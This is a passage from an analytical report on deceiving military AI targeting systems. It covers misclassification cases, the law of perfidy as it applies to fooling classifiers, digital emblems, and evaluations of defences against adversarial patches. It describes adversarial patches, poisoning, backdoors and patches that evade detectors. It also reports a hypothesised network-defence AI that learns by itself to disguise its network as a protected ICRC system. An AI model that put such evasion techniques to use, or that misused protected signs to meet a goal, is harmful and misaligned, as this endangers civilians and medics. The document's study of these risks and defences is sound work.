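Misclassification can also cause friendly-fire deaths. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the software's criteria for this label were too broad, and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed.

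The software followed rules that engineers had written, but it erred much as a trained network might. It identified objects partly by how they moved, and an aircraft descending towards its base fit the criteria for a threat. There was no sign of enemy deception. A US Defense Science Board study later noted that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

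A correct label can also contribute to such a strike. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so correctly labelling a tank as a T-72 does not show whose it is. Crews can mark their vehicles, but the enemy can copy the markings. If an army disguises its trucks as civilian ones, its own drone crews have to know about the disguise, and every extra person who knows makes it harder to keep secret.

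### Civilians who match the pattern

Aid workers do many things that soldiers do. According to Just Security, they travel in organised convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds and rely heavily on radios. They also talk regularly to armed groups so that nobody attacks them by mistake. A model trained mainly on front-line combat may have few examples of aid workers labelled as harmless. The article says that protective emblems and aid logos also appear to be missing from training data, but armies keep that data secret, so outsiders can't confirm this.

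Civilian imitation makes this worse when developers respond by retraining. Suppose that 10 of the 20 military vehicles on the invented road now look exactly like a common covered lorry, and that 200 of the civilian vehicles are lorries of that type. Developers add pictures of the disguised vehicles to the training set, labelled "military". No threshold can separate them from the civilian lorries, so the model flags either all 210 or none. If it flags them, 95% of those flags are wrong. Only evidence from another source, such as where the lorry was loaded, can tell them apart.

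Someone could also deliberately make a civilian object look like a target. The methods that computed a "rifle" pattern for a turtle's shell could compute a "military vehicle" pattern for the roof of a delivery van, though printing, distance and unfamiliar models would weaken it in the same way. An attacker might do this to waste the enemy's weapons, or to provoke a strike on civilians and publicise it. Patterns can also have this effect by accident, as Marijan warned about logos that resemble a military marking. As far as the published evidence shows, none of the strikes described here involved such a pattern.

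### Misattribution and escalation

When a military AI system fails in a crisis, a government may not know whether an enemy caused the failure. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study commissioned by the British foreign ministry, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI and critical infrastructure could affect relations between states. It concludes that states could miscalculate or mistrust one another because attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions and attackers are hard to identify. Non-state groups add to the problem because they can obtain the same techniques.

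A government that mistakes a malfunction for an attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing, while one that mistakes an attack for a malfunction may keep relying on a system that an enemy can blind at will. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks cause one in five failures during a crisis. Suspicion is then reasonable, but a government that retaliated after every failure would be wrong four times out of five.

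Investigation can establish the cause, but it takes time. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the Minab strike that the US was responsible, yet investigators needed months to work out why it had happened, even with access to their own side's records and staff. A commander whose warning software suddenly stops showing an opponent's missile launchers may have only minutes to work out why.

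The most serious danger in the RAND findings is that an attack meant to disrupt conventional forces could accidentally affect nuclear forces, because some communications and control systems serve both. The victim might then mistake the attack for preparation for a first strike. The study recommends that governments agree on ways to contact adversaries during such incidents, set clear red lines and share information with allies. It also warns that even a perceived weakness in Britain's AI could make its defence less credible. Scenarios of this kind can illustrate how a crisis might develop without establishing how likely it is.

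AI outside the nuclear forces can also add to the pressure. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* says that it may leave leaders less time to decide, and that opaque recommendations can bias them towards acting. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists advice that causes unintended escalation as a possible failure of decision support software.

In the Atlantic Council report, Dominika Kunertova argues that the vulnerabilities of military AI are similar in kind to existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ because armies may come to depend on AI to see and decide. The experts she consulted ranked people as the most vulnerable part of these systems, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. She concludes that the offensive use of AI does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, since governments respond to damage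 and casualties, whatever software the attacker used.

Danks comes closer to calling the problem new. He accepts that intelligence has always been open to deception, but argues that deceiving AI can cause errors no person would make. Kunertova and Danks are comparing different things. Corrupting an enemy's information is an old aim, as Kunertova says, and civilian imitation deceives software in much the same way as it deceives people. Danks's point applies mainly to computed patterns. It matters for escalation because commanders judge a surprising report partly by asking what mistake could have produced it. An experienced officer knows how a tired lookout makes mistakes, but has much less basis for guessing how a neural network does.

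## The law on deceiving a targeting system

Most of the deceptions described so far are lawful in war. The main treaty rule, Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and dummy gun crews fit this description. Kwik thinks computed patterns usually do too, since an expert manual on air and missile warfare lists false optical, electronic and acoustic signals among lawful ruses.

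### Ruses, perfidy and emblems

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that trust. A soldier commits perfidy if he raises a white flag and then shoots the troops who come to accept his surrender, or if he poses as a civilian to get close enough to kill.

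Sean Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, explains in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020) that soldiers may blend into a man-made background such as a city, but may not hide in a crowd by pretending to be civilians. By Price's reasoning, an army could paint a rocket launcher to match a warehouse wall, but could not disguise it as a bakery van to get within range of enemy soldiers and kill them.

Governments and lawyers disagree about the rule's scope. The US and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and the US military's law of war manual leaves capture out of the prohibition. Article 37 does not mention failed attempts. An ICRC commentary includes them, but the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential, non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, records disagreement among its experts. Price also notes that objects cannot be killed or injured. A disguised lorry that launches drones at parked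 aircraft and hurts nobody therefore seems to fall outside Article 37.

The rules on recognised emblems, such as the red cross and the flag of truce, are stricter than those on posing as a civilian. An army may not put a red cross on an ammunition truck, even if the truck never attacks anyone. It also may not send soldiers out under a flag of truce merely to delay the enemy. Civilians have no emblem of their own, so posing as a civilian is mainly a breach when it leads to death, injury or capture.

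### Whether a machine can be "led to believe"

*Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) reports that lawyers have generally taken the belief, confidence and trust described in Article 37 to require a conscious mind. If they are right, deceiving a classifier is not perfidy unless it also deceives a person.

The Tallinn experts disagreed about a related example in which an attacker kills enemy officials by sending malware that their pacemakers accept as an update from the manufacturer. A majority considered this perfidy, while the others held that confidence requires human involvement.

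Price agrees with the minority. He argues that an adversary is a person or a group of people, and that computers process information without believing it. US military commission law and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". He also thinks a wider rule would be unworkable. Nobody can say what it means for software to trust something, and designers could manufacture a legal claim by programming their software to log "accepted due to civilian status". Hidden malware nearly always imitates the civilian code around it, so a wider rule would outlaw most cyber operations and armies would ignore it.

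That last argument is weaker for vehicles on a road, where an army can usually hide a truck without making it look like an ambulance. Price's comparison with passwords applies better. The law lets an army use stolen enemy passwords because each side is responsible for guarding its own, and Price says the same should apply to military computer systems. But an army can keep a password secret and change it daily, whereas a hospital has to display its sign. The features a classifier has learned fall between the two. The army can keep them secret and change them by retraining, but the crews of real ambulances depend on them and cannot choose them.

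The objection Price takes most seriously is that his rule treats attacks with the same outcome differently. The attack is perfidy if the pacemaker's owner taps "accept" on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs the update automatically. Price answers that the rule punishes a particular kind of deception, not the deaths, since the officials were lawful targets anyway.

White, Kwik and Velenczei argue the opposite in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a protected registry. A surveillance system labels the convoy medical, and a second system accepts the label and withholds fire, without any person misreading a sign. The convoy then launches attack drones that kill the defenders.

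On their functional reading, a system relies on a sign if the sign causes it to hold back an otherwise lawful attack. The test is the effect on the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They limit this to cases where the people who design or operate the attacking system deliberately imitate a protected sign to deceive the enemy's recognition software, cause that software to hold fire, and exploit the pause to harm people. In 2024, Kwik had preferred Price's position, writing that machines cannot be fooled because they only execute their programming.

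White and colleagues support their reading with what they call the compliance paradox, which is that the more faithfully a system respects protected signs, the easier it is to exploit. Suppose one system holds fire for 99% of vehicles that transmit a medical code, and another for only 50%. An army that copies the code gets nearly all its armed vehicles past the first system and half past the second. The second is harder to exploit only because it also fails to protect half of the real ambulances. If copying the code were lawful, armies would have a reason to build systems like the second.

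Price foresees the same danger, and expects that armies might relax their software's standards or stop using systems that distinguish civilians better than people do. He would respond by changing the rules on emblems. The functional reading fits the purpose of Article 37 better, since a false medical sign endangers real medics whether a person or a computer reads it. But that reading would be harder to use in a criminal trial, because the court would have to explain how a classifier counts as one of the "persons" in the definition.

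### A pattern that only a model reads as "ambulance"

The disagreement is strongest over a computed pattern that looks meaningless to people but that a model labels "ambulance". The table applies each argument to four scenarios that could follow if an army puts such a pattern on an armoured vehicle.

| What happens | Price | White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon holds fire, and the vehicle's crew then kills enemy soldiers | Not perfidy | Perfidy |
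| An operator sees the label "ambulance" and cancels the strike, and the crew then kills enemy soldiers | Perfidy | Perfidy |
| The army meant only to hide the vehicle, and the model happened to output "ambulance" | Not perfidy | Not perfidy |
| The vehicle drives past and harms nobody | No breach of Article 37 | No breach of Article 37 |

The answers differ only when no person sees the label. With a decision aid, an operator sees the false label and then believes something false about legal protection. It doesn't matter that the operator never saw the pattern. Nor does it matter that the soldiers who died were somewhere else, since the Tallinn experts accepted that the person deceived need not be the victim.

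Price discusses a similar case, a sticker that an autonomous weapon would classify as a red cross but that people could not recognise. He suggests extending the ban on misusing emblems to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. This would cover the fourth case, because the ban applies even if nobody is hurt. But a model may have learned to recognise ambulances from their boxy shape or roof lights. A pattern that imitates those features doesn't imitate an emblem, so Price's extension might not cover it.

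Intent is hard to prove in most deceptions, since a government could claim that the false label was an accident. White and colleagues expect that investigators would often need access to the attacking system. If the pattern was computed, the attacker's own software could show whether the label was intended, because the code has to specify a goal. Code that raises the "ambulance" score is hard to explain as camouflage. If the code only lowers the score for the true label, the result may be a label nobody chose. When Thys and colleagues lowered the "person" score along with the objectness score, one patch came out as a teddy bear. Kwik also distinguishes forcing a protected label from hiding, and points out that someone without access to the enemy's system often can't know which label it gave.

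Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a system detect dozens of non-existent civilians on a roof, so that it cancels a strike to avoid civilian deaths. Using real civilians to prevent a strike is human shielding, which the law prohibits. His first instinct is that imaginary civilians don't count as human shields, because nobody is put in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

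### When the maker of a pattern becomes the attacker

A pattern that draws fire can make it unclear who the attacker is. In Kwik's example of handbags labelled as rifles, an army makes an enemy's autonomous weapon shoot at shoppers in a market instead of at the army's soldiers. The enemy owns the weapon, but the army caused it to fire at the shoppers. The law places its strictest duties on the attacker, who must check that the target is military, refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take feasible steps to reduce that harm. If each side says the other was the attacker, both may deny that these duties were theirs.

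Lawyers increasingly treat a cyber operation as an attack if it has violent effects. Kwik applies the same reasoning to patterns, such as one on a bag, which are not violent in themselves. He then asks what the maker intended and could reasonably foresee.

| What the maker of the pattern wants | Is the maker an attacker? |
|---|---|
| The weapon strikes its own side | Yes |
| The weapon strikes civilians | Yes |
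| The weapon wastes its fire, no matter on what | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon becomes less accurate in general | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon misses the maker's own troops | Usually not |

An army that hands out bags with an adversarial pattern to get shoppers killed is attacking civilians and may be committing a war crime. An army that only wants to draw fire away from its soldiers, and doesn't care where the fire goes, is also an attacker in Kwik's view, because it can foresee what will happen in a crowded market. An army that put the same pattern on barrels in an empty field would be much less likely to count as an attacker.

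The *Oslo Manual* (2020), another non-binding expert text, is more lenient. It shifts the attacker's duties to someone who interferes with a weapon to choose its target, hit civilians or cause indiscriminate strikes. If an interferer only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the duties appear to stay with its owner. William Boothby, a British legal scholar, likewise distinguishes taking over a weapon from a "parry", in which the defender deflects the violence without choosing where it lands. Kwik goes further because even a careful owner may be unable to spot a computed pattern before the weapon fires.

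If a patterned bag shifts the duties because the deception is hard to detect, it is hard to see why a well-forged report would not do the same. During the Second World War, British false intelligence led German bombers to hit civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The Germans couldn't easily detect that deception either, yet Kwik accepts that a bomb that misses because of misdirection still counts as an attack by the side that dropped it.

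Foreseeability is also hard to establish because patterns transfer unpredictably between models. A maker who never tested a pattern on a similar model could claim not to have known that it would cause shooting. Kwik's standard of reasonable foreseeability should rule out deliberate ignorance as a defence, but a court would still have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

Timing also affects whether poisoning a model's training data counts as an attack. Suppose someone poisons the data so that the model fires more readily, but the enemy will not use the model for another month. Kwik thinks that any harm is then too uncertain for the poisoning to be an attack. A backdoor, which makes a poisoned model misbehave only when it detects a chosen trigger, is more likely to qualify because its maker decides when and where to use the trigger.

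Someone who makes an adversarial pattern has some duties towards civilians even if they are not an attacker. Kwik says that nobody may use a pattern if it will obviously cause a weapon to attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. But in less obvious cases, the maker doesn't have to weigh the military benefit against the expected civilian harm, whereas an attacker would.

### The duties of the system's owner

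An enemy's unlawful deception does not release the weapon's owner from the law. If an army has used fake ambulances, its opponent must still avoid attacking real ones, which may mean checking more carefully before firing. Kwik says owners must keep monitoring their systems, make them resistant to manipulation and intervene when they become unreliable. He limits this responsibility to manipulation that an owner could foresee and identify. An army that trained a model on unchecked data would therefore have a weaker excuse than one that took careful precautions but missed a sophisticated backdoor.

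The owner of a targeting system can't hand its legal duties to the software. The ICRC (2026) holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. It is particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, because users may be unable to predict or explain what these weapons do.

Just Security argues that precautions should include teaching targeting software to recognise protected emblems, a step the US Department of Defense does not specifically require. It proposes pass-or-fail tests in which a system must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that the system had been checked for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The ICRC would help set standards for training data.

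Such a test would need many images. If a system passed 20 independent trials without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation used earlier for the 21 failed decals. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a mistake, and testers would have to repeat them for each sensor and at different distances and in different weather. A system that passed would protect real medics better but would also be more reliably fooled by a false red cross.

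### Systems that learn to misuse protected signs

Software might start misusing protected signs without anyone telling it to. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, Lieber Institute, 2025) considers programs that defend military networks and learn by trial and error, earning a reward for reducing the number of successful attacks. Such a program could discover from past data that attackers hit ICRC systems less often. If it can create decoys, it might then disguise its network as an ICRC one. Kwik and Wiese present this as a realistic possibility, not as something a program has already done.

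Kwik and Wiese conclude that the disguise would probably be unlawful even if no person intended or foresaw it, because the ban on misusing emblems requires neither intent nor successful deception. It would also not matter whether the disguise fooled a person or another program. Disguising the network as an ordinary civilian one seems permissible if the program only defends the network.

It is less clear what counts as an emblem online. A fake website displaying a red cross fairly clearly uses one, but lawyers disagree about whether web domains, network addresses and other identifying data count. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a false "@icrc.org" email address counts as one.

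The same thing could happen with vehicle patterns. Software designed only to stop an enemy model from labelling a truck as military might produce a pattern that the model labels "ambulance", because that error is the easiest to cause. The pattern might not resemble any emblem, and nobody would have intended the protected label, so neither the emblem rules nor the rule against perfidy would clearly apply. White and colleagues leave such cases open. If the army learned of the pattern's effect and kept using it to get close enough to kill, its intent would be much easier to show.

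For network defence, Kwik and Wiese recommend that people train the programs not to imitate certain signs, domains and addresses. They admit that this is technically difficult when a program has a very large number of possible actions.

### Emblems that machines can read

A painted red cross is hard for many sensors to recognise. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and one by medics. Small painted emblems are almost the only visible difference between them, and a thermal camera or radar might not register these. The paper, from the German armed forces' university and staff college, proposes an emblem that several sensors can detect.

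A hospital would constantly broadcast its position and a secure code by radar. An approaching weapon would compare this position with its own and check a database to see whether the position and code belonged to a protected site. It would then send a radio query to a tag at the hospital and break off if the tag replied. The broadcast could also give up to 30 seconds' warning of a missile, which might be enough time to get some people out.

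To prevent forgery, each emblem would carry a digital certificate, like the ones browsers use to check a website's identity. Hinck and colleagues suggest that the ICRC could be the central authority. It could withdraw a certificate after misuse, or cancel every certificate held by an offending side. Cancelling them all would be a severe penalty because it would also remove the emblem from that side's real hospitals.

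The scheme has several weak points. Some attack drones have no link to an operator, so they probably couldn't query a database either. An enemy could jam the hospital's broadcast, and a false satellite position could make the weapon check the wrong place. A certificate proves who issued the emblem, but not that the building contains only patients. An army could misuse a valid emblem to halt an attack, and Hinck and colleagues expect this to be more tempting than misusing a painted emblem. Even if a person could override the emblem, the delay might give the defenders time to destroy the weapon.

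Mobile medics are harder to protect because they have no fixed position to list in a database. Hinck and colleagues suggest short-range radio tags for medical vehicles. They also consider fitting a tag to every handheld weapon and treating anyone without a tag as protected. A soldier could defeat this by removing the tag, and an enemy could use the tags to track soldiers. Another suggestion is to train models to recognise from posture that someone is wounded or surrendering, but soldiers could learn which postures the model treats as protected and imitate them.

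A Just Security article describes these technical hurdles as high and proposes first testing whether software recognises the existing emblems. The law may be easier to adapt. According to Linker's early proposal for a digital emblem, Additional Protocol I already covers identification by radar transponder and radio signal, and has a streamlined procedure for updating those rules.

Work on emblems for computer networks is further along. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (Vignati, 2026) describes the ICRC's Digital Emblem Project, which is developing an authenticated sign to mark protected assets, such as a hospital's computers, during cyber operations. The project's second phase began in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical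 standards for the internet, are working on a common design, but their list of requirements, *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft that month.

A certificate could make the "ambulance" pattern less useful, because paint can't produce a valid digital signature. A targeting system could treat a signed emblem as strong evidence that a vehicle is medical, and send any unsigned "ambulance" label to a person to check. It could not treat a missing signature as permission to fire, because many real ambulances would lack the equipment and civilians are entitled to protection without any emblem.

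## Making the models harder to fool

A digital signature can identify an ambulance, but it can't help a model find a truck disguised by a computed pattern or unusual paint. Developers can train the model on such disguises, remove suspicious parts of an image before the model processes it, or let the model decline to label what it doesn't recognise. They have tested these defences mainly on cars, pedestrians and everyday photographs, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to defeat the defences.

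### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each labelled image, software computes a pattern that makes the current network err as badly as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. It computes a new pattern at the next step, because the old one may no longer work. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

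$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the attacker's change to the image. $L$ measures the error of the network $f_\theta$. The inner maximization searches for the most damaging change within an allowed set $\Delta$, such as all patches of a certain size. The outer minimization trains the network as usual, but on the attacked images.

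The finished network has the same structure with different weights, so it runs as fast as before, but training is much slower. If each attack takes ten steps, and each step needs about as much computing as a training step, training takes about eleven times as long.

Adversarial training also tends to make the network less accurate on unaltered images. Some cues, such as fine texture, help it recognise real trucks but are easy for an attacker to manipulate, and adversarial training makes the network rely on them less. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite losses of up to 20% in accuracy on unaltered images for a popular form of the method, and a 36% drop in mean average precision for one detector. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that all the adversarial training schemes it reviewed for detectors reduced accuracy. To limit the loss,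 *IPG* (2025) keeps half of the training images free of patches.

The protection extends only as far as $\Delta$. A network trained on small patches has not been trained on full-coverage textures. Even inside $\Delta$, it is trained only on the patterns that the developer's attack software finds. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested a version of adversarial training in which the detector also learns to recognise patches as objects. After the detector was trained on a large collection of patches, its average precision (AP) for people was at least 70.9 with five kinds of patch from the collection, but 22.4 and 37.5 with two kinds of clothing pattern that were not in the collection.

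### Random patches and black backgrounds

Adversarial training needs more labelled images than an army is likely to have for one stretch of road. Wang and colleagues tried it with the 780 training images of the side street where Du and colleagues had tested their roof patches. They found it too unstable to be useful. Their alternative, ARMOR, uses random patches instead of computed ones.

The first stage takes a detector that already recognises cars and trains it on ordinary images of the street. The second stage blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes a patch of random pixels onto the middle of each car, so the detector has to find cars without help from the background and with part of each car covered. The last stage mixes the original images back in, because a detector trained on blacked-out images can learn that anything not black is a car. The detector's AP on images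 without patches had fallen to 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1 before the last stage, and was 1.00 afterwards.

The table shows the average objectness score for cars in the test images. Detectors usually discard anything below 0.50.

| Training on images of the street | No patch | Patch computed against the original model | Printed patch of the same kind | Patch computed against the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
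| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

ARMOR slightly lowered the detector's confidence on ordinary cars but greatly raised it on patched ones. Most of that increase came from blacking out the backgrounds. Random patches alone raised the score in the last column from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the blacked-out backgrounds raised it to 0.59. This fits the earlier evidence that classifiers rely too much on surroundings. ARMOR also adds no computation per video frame, because the finished detector processes unmasked images in the usual way.

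ARMOR's score fell from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, when Wang and colleagues started the attack from random colours instead of an existing patch. ARMOR also did poorly on fast toy cars that blurred in the picture, scoring 0.65 without a patch, while a model with ordinary training scored 0.95. It did better on drone footage of a car park, scoring 0.90 without a patch and 0.71 with one computed against it. These tests used patches on or around cars, so they do not show how ARMOR would perform against a texture covering a whole vehicle.

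The scores also make ordinary training look worse than it was. Under the patch that cut its average score to 0.14, the ordinarily trained detector still had an AP of 0.95, so it must have scored the cars higher than nearly everything else in the pictures. A much lower threshold would have recovered most of them. But the test had only 63 images of one street, and the same threshold might produce many false positives elsewhere.

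### Retraining on images from the field

The middle row of the table shows the effect of simply retraining a model on new labelled images from the place where an army will use it. The retrained model is better at finding unaltered cars and somewhat better at resisting a patch computed against the old version, but the gain against patches disappears once an attacker computes one against the new version. Retraining is more promising against striped paint, because crews who paint trucks without access to the model can't compute a replacement pattern.

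When a model is retrained on only a few hundred images, the human work probably takes longer than the computing. Wang and colleagues note that raw aerial footage is plentiful but labels are scarce, because every site has its own camera angle, height and lighting. If 800 images contain five vehicles each and a person needs ten seconds to draw and label a box, labelling takes about 11 hours. Someone also has to check that the retrained model still recognises undisguised vehicles, and then load it onto the drones.

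Training on strike videos brings in the decoy problem described earlier. In the invented example where 30 of 110 strikes hit dummies, labelling every target "truck" would make 27% of the new labels wrong. Confirming what each strike hit before labelling it would avoid many of these errors but slow the update.

### Finding and removing a patch

Patch removal software searches each image for suspicious areas and paints over them before the image reaches the detector, which is left unchanged. SAC outlines patches with a network trained on examples. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where a pixel's value is hard to predict from its neighbours. PAD looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings and respond differently to image compression. NutNet uses a generative model of ordinary images and flags whatever does not fit it.

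Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences of this general kind on photographs of people, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. With patches and no defence, the average AP was 30.7. NutNet raised it to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and SAC to 60.9. NutNet was among the fastest, while PAD took about 30 seconds per image, enough time for a camera running at 30 frames a second to record 900 more. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes another removal method, designed for the small computers that a drone might carry, but its detection tests also used people.

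PAD was less successful with cars seen from above. In the side-street images, it scored 0.94 without a patch and 0.48 with a patch computed against the original model. In one picture with two patched cars, a version of PAD covered only one of the patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch was covered, probably because the covering left little of the roof visible.

Removing patches can also erase the target. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres, PAD found the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches, and painting over a person hides them as effectively as a successful attack does.

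Some attackers use image generators to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog. The areas that SAC marked overlapped one such type of patch by only 0.07%, and AP did not improve at all. Another program, DIFFender, lowered AP from 73.5 to 67.5. Earlier researchers thought that these patches escaped detection because they had less of the fine, high-contrast detail found in other patches. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in this detail and concluded that the programs miss natural-looking patches because they don't resemble the patches used in training.

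However, an attacker who uses these natural-looking patches to escape the search gives up much of the pattern's effect. Without any defence, AP was 73.5 with the type that defeated SAC, compared with 36.6 for one of the more obvious designs. *IAP* (2025) reports nearly invisible patches that got past six defences and succeeded every time against SAC. These patches fooled image classifiers through subtle colour changes, which a printer and a distant camera would probably destroy.

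Training on a wider variety of patches helps. Retraining three defences on the new collection raised their AP by an average of 15.1 points. The average gain was 9.6 points for patterns like those in the collection and 28.7 for the two unfamiliar clothing patterns, which had more room for improvement. SAC's rise from 4.2 to 71.3 on one of the unfamiliar patterns alone accounts for over a fifth of the total gain.

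No amount of training would make removal work on a full-coverage texture, because painting over the texture means painting over the vehicle.

### A guarantee from masks

A defence that searches for a patch can miss it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids the search by covering each possible patch location in turn and comparing the classifier's outputs. For some images, this method can prove that no patch up to a certain size will change the label.

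Suppose an image of a truck is a row of six cells, and an attacker can place a patch over any two neighbouring cells. The developer prepares five masks, which cover cells 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, so one of them always covers the whole patch.

Suppose the patch is on cells 5–6, and the classifier outputs "shed" whenever any of the patch is visible. Software runs the classifier five times, with a different mask each time. Four runs give "shed", and the run that hides cells 5–6 gives "truck". A majority vote would be wrong, so the software checks the minority label. It keeps cells 5–6 masked and adds each of the five masks in turn. The patch stays hidden in all five runs, they all give "truck", and the software accepts that label.

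An attacker can't fake this agreement. If a mask leaves part of the patch visible and produces a false minority answer, such as "tree", one of the added masks will cover the patch and the model will answer "truck" in that run, so the software rejects "tree". If no minority answer passes the test, the software returns the majority answer.

The proof requires the classifier to recognise the truck from whatever any two masks leave visible:

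$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all masks } m_i, m_j$$

Here $x \odot m_i$ is the unaltered image $x$ with the cells under mask $m_i$ blanked out. Developers check this condition on test images whose correct label $y$ they know. If it holds for an image, the guarantee covers any pattern the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Three masks of three cells each, covering cells 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, would also hide any two-cell patch and would need fewer runs. But the first and last masks together cover the whole truck, so this set could not guarantee anything. The same trade-off applies to real systems, because using fewer masks means making each one larger.

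PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs. It guaranteed the right label for 62.1% of images against a single square patch covering up to 2% of the image. The 62.1% figure estimates how often the defence will hold in use, but an operator cannot tell from it whether a particular new image is safe. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking method that can certify the recovered label for a patched image after deployment. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

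The guarantee is much weaker when a small detail decides the label. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs, because a single mask could hide the symbol in the middle. When they trained one of these classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, the certified share rose from 4.8% to 60.0%. A similar problem would arise with the two British armoured vehicles that differ visibly only in their painted emblems. A mask over the red cross would hide the only visible evidence that the vehicle is an ambulance, and training the classifier could not restore that evidence.

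### The same idea for detectors

PatchCleanser labels one object per image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is designed for detectors. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector on each side of each line, with the other side blacked out. This takes 120 runs per image, in addition to the normal one. If one side contains enough of a truck and none of the patch, the detector can find the truck there, and *ObjectSeeker* adds the truck's box to the output.

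Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.3 to 92.9 AP on a standard set of everyday photographs. The guarantee depends strongly on where the patch is. The figures below are the shares of objects that no single square patch covering 1% of the image could hide.

| Position of the patch | Objects guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% |
| On the object | 18.0% |

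A patch on a truck belongs in the last row, where the guarantee is only that the detector will find some part of the object, however small. In a small trial with two patches, each half the size, the guarantee for patches on objects covered 5.1% and took about 800 combinations of masks per frame. The guarantee doesn't apply to a full-coverage texture, since no mask can hide the texture and leave the truck visible. It doesn't apply to decoys either, because they contain no patch to mask.

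A guarantee that covers patches of up to 1% of the picture can also stop applying as a drone approaches the patch. A patch two metres square takes up 0.5% of a picture that covers 40 by 20 metres of ground. When the drone has halved its distance, the picture covers 20 by 10 metres and the patch takes up 2% of it.

Speed is less of an obstacle for a ground station than for a drone. ObjectSeeker could process 25 frames a second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, its designers estimate. A small attack drone is unlikely to have room or power for eight processors, but an intelligence unit could use them to analyse recorded video.

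Zheng and colleagues tested both defenses with one patch per image and YOLOv3 as the detector. ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.2 and NutNet reached 87.4. NutNet clearly did better against that attack, but it offers no guarantee against other attacks.

### Refusing to label

Developers can add a test that compares an image's features with those of the training images and withholds the classifier's label if they differ too much. Such a test might catch striped trucks and computed patches, but a lorry that convincingly imitates civilian traffic would pass because it resembles the training images.

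Every test of this kind also rejects some ordinary images. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), a program that screens images for manipulation rejected 5.13% to 5.55% of unaltered ones. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence that raises an alarm when it finds signs of a hidden object, gave a false alarm on 5.2% of unaltered images in one of ObjectSeeker's comparisons. At 30 frames a second, that rate would mean about three false alarms every two seconds, though in real video they would probably come in bursts.

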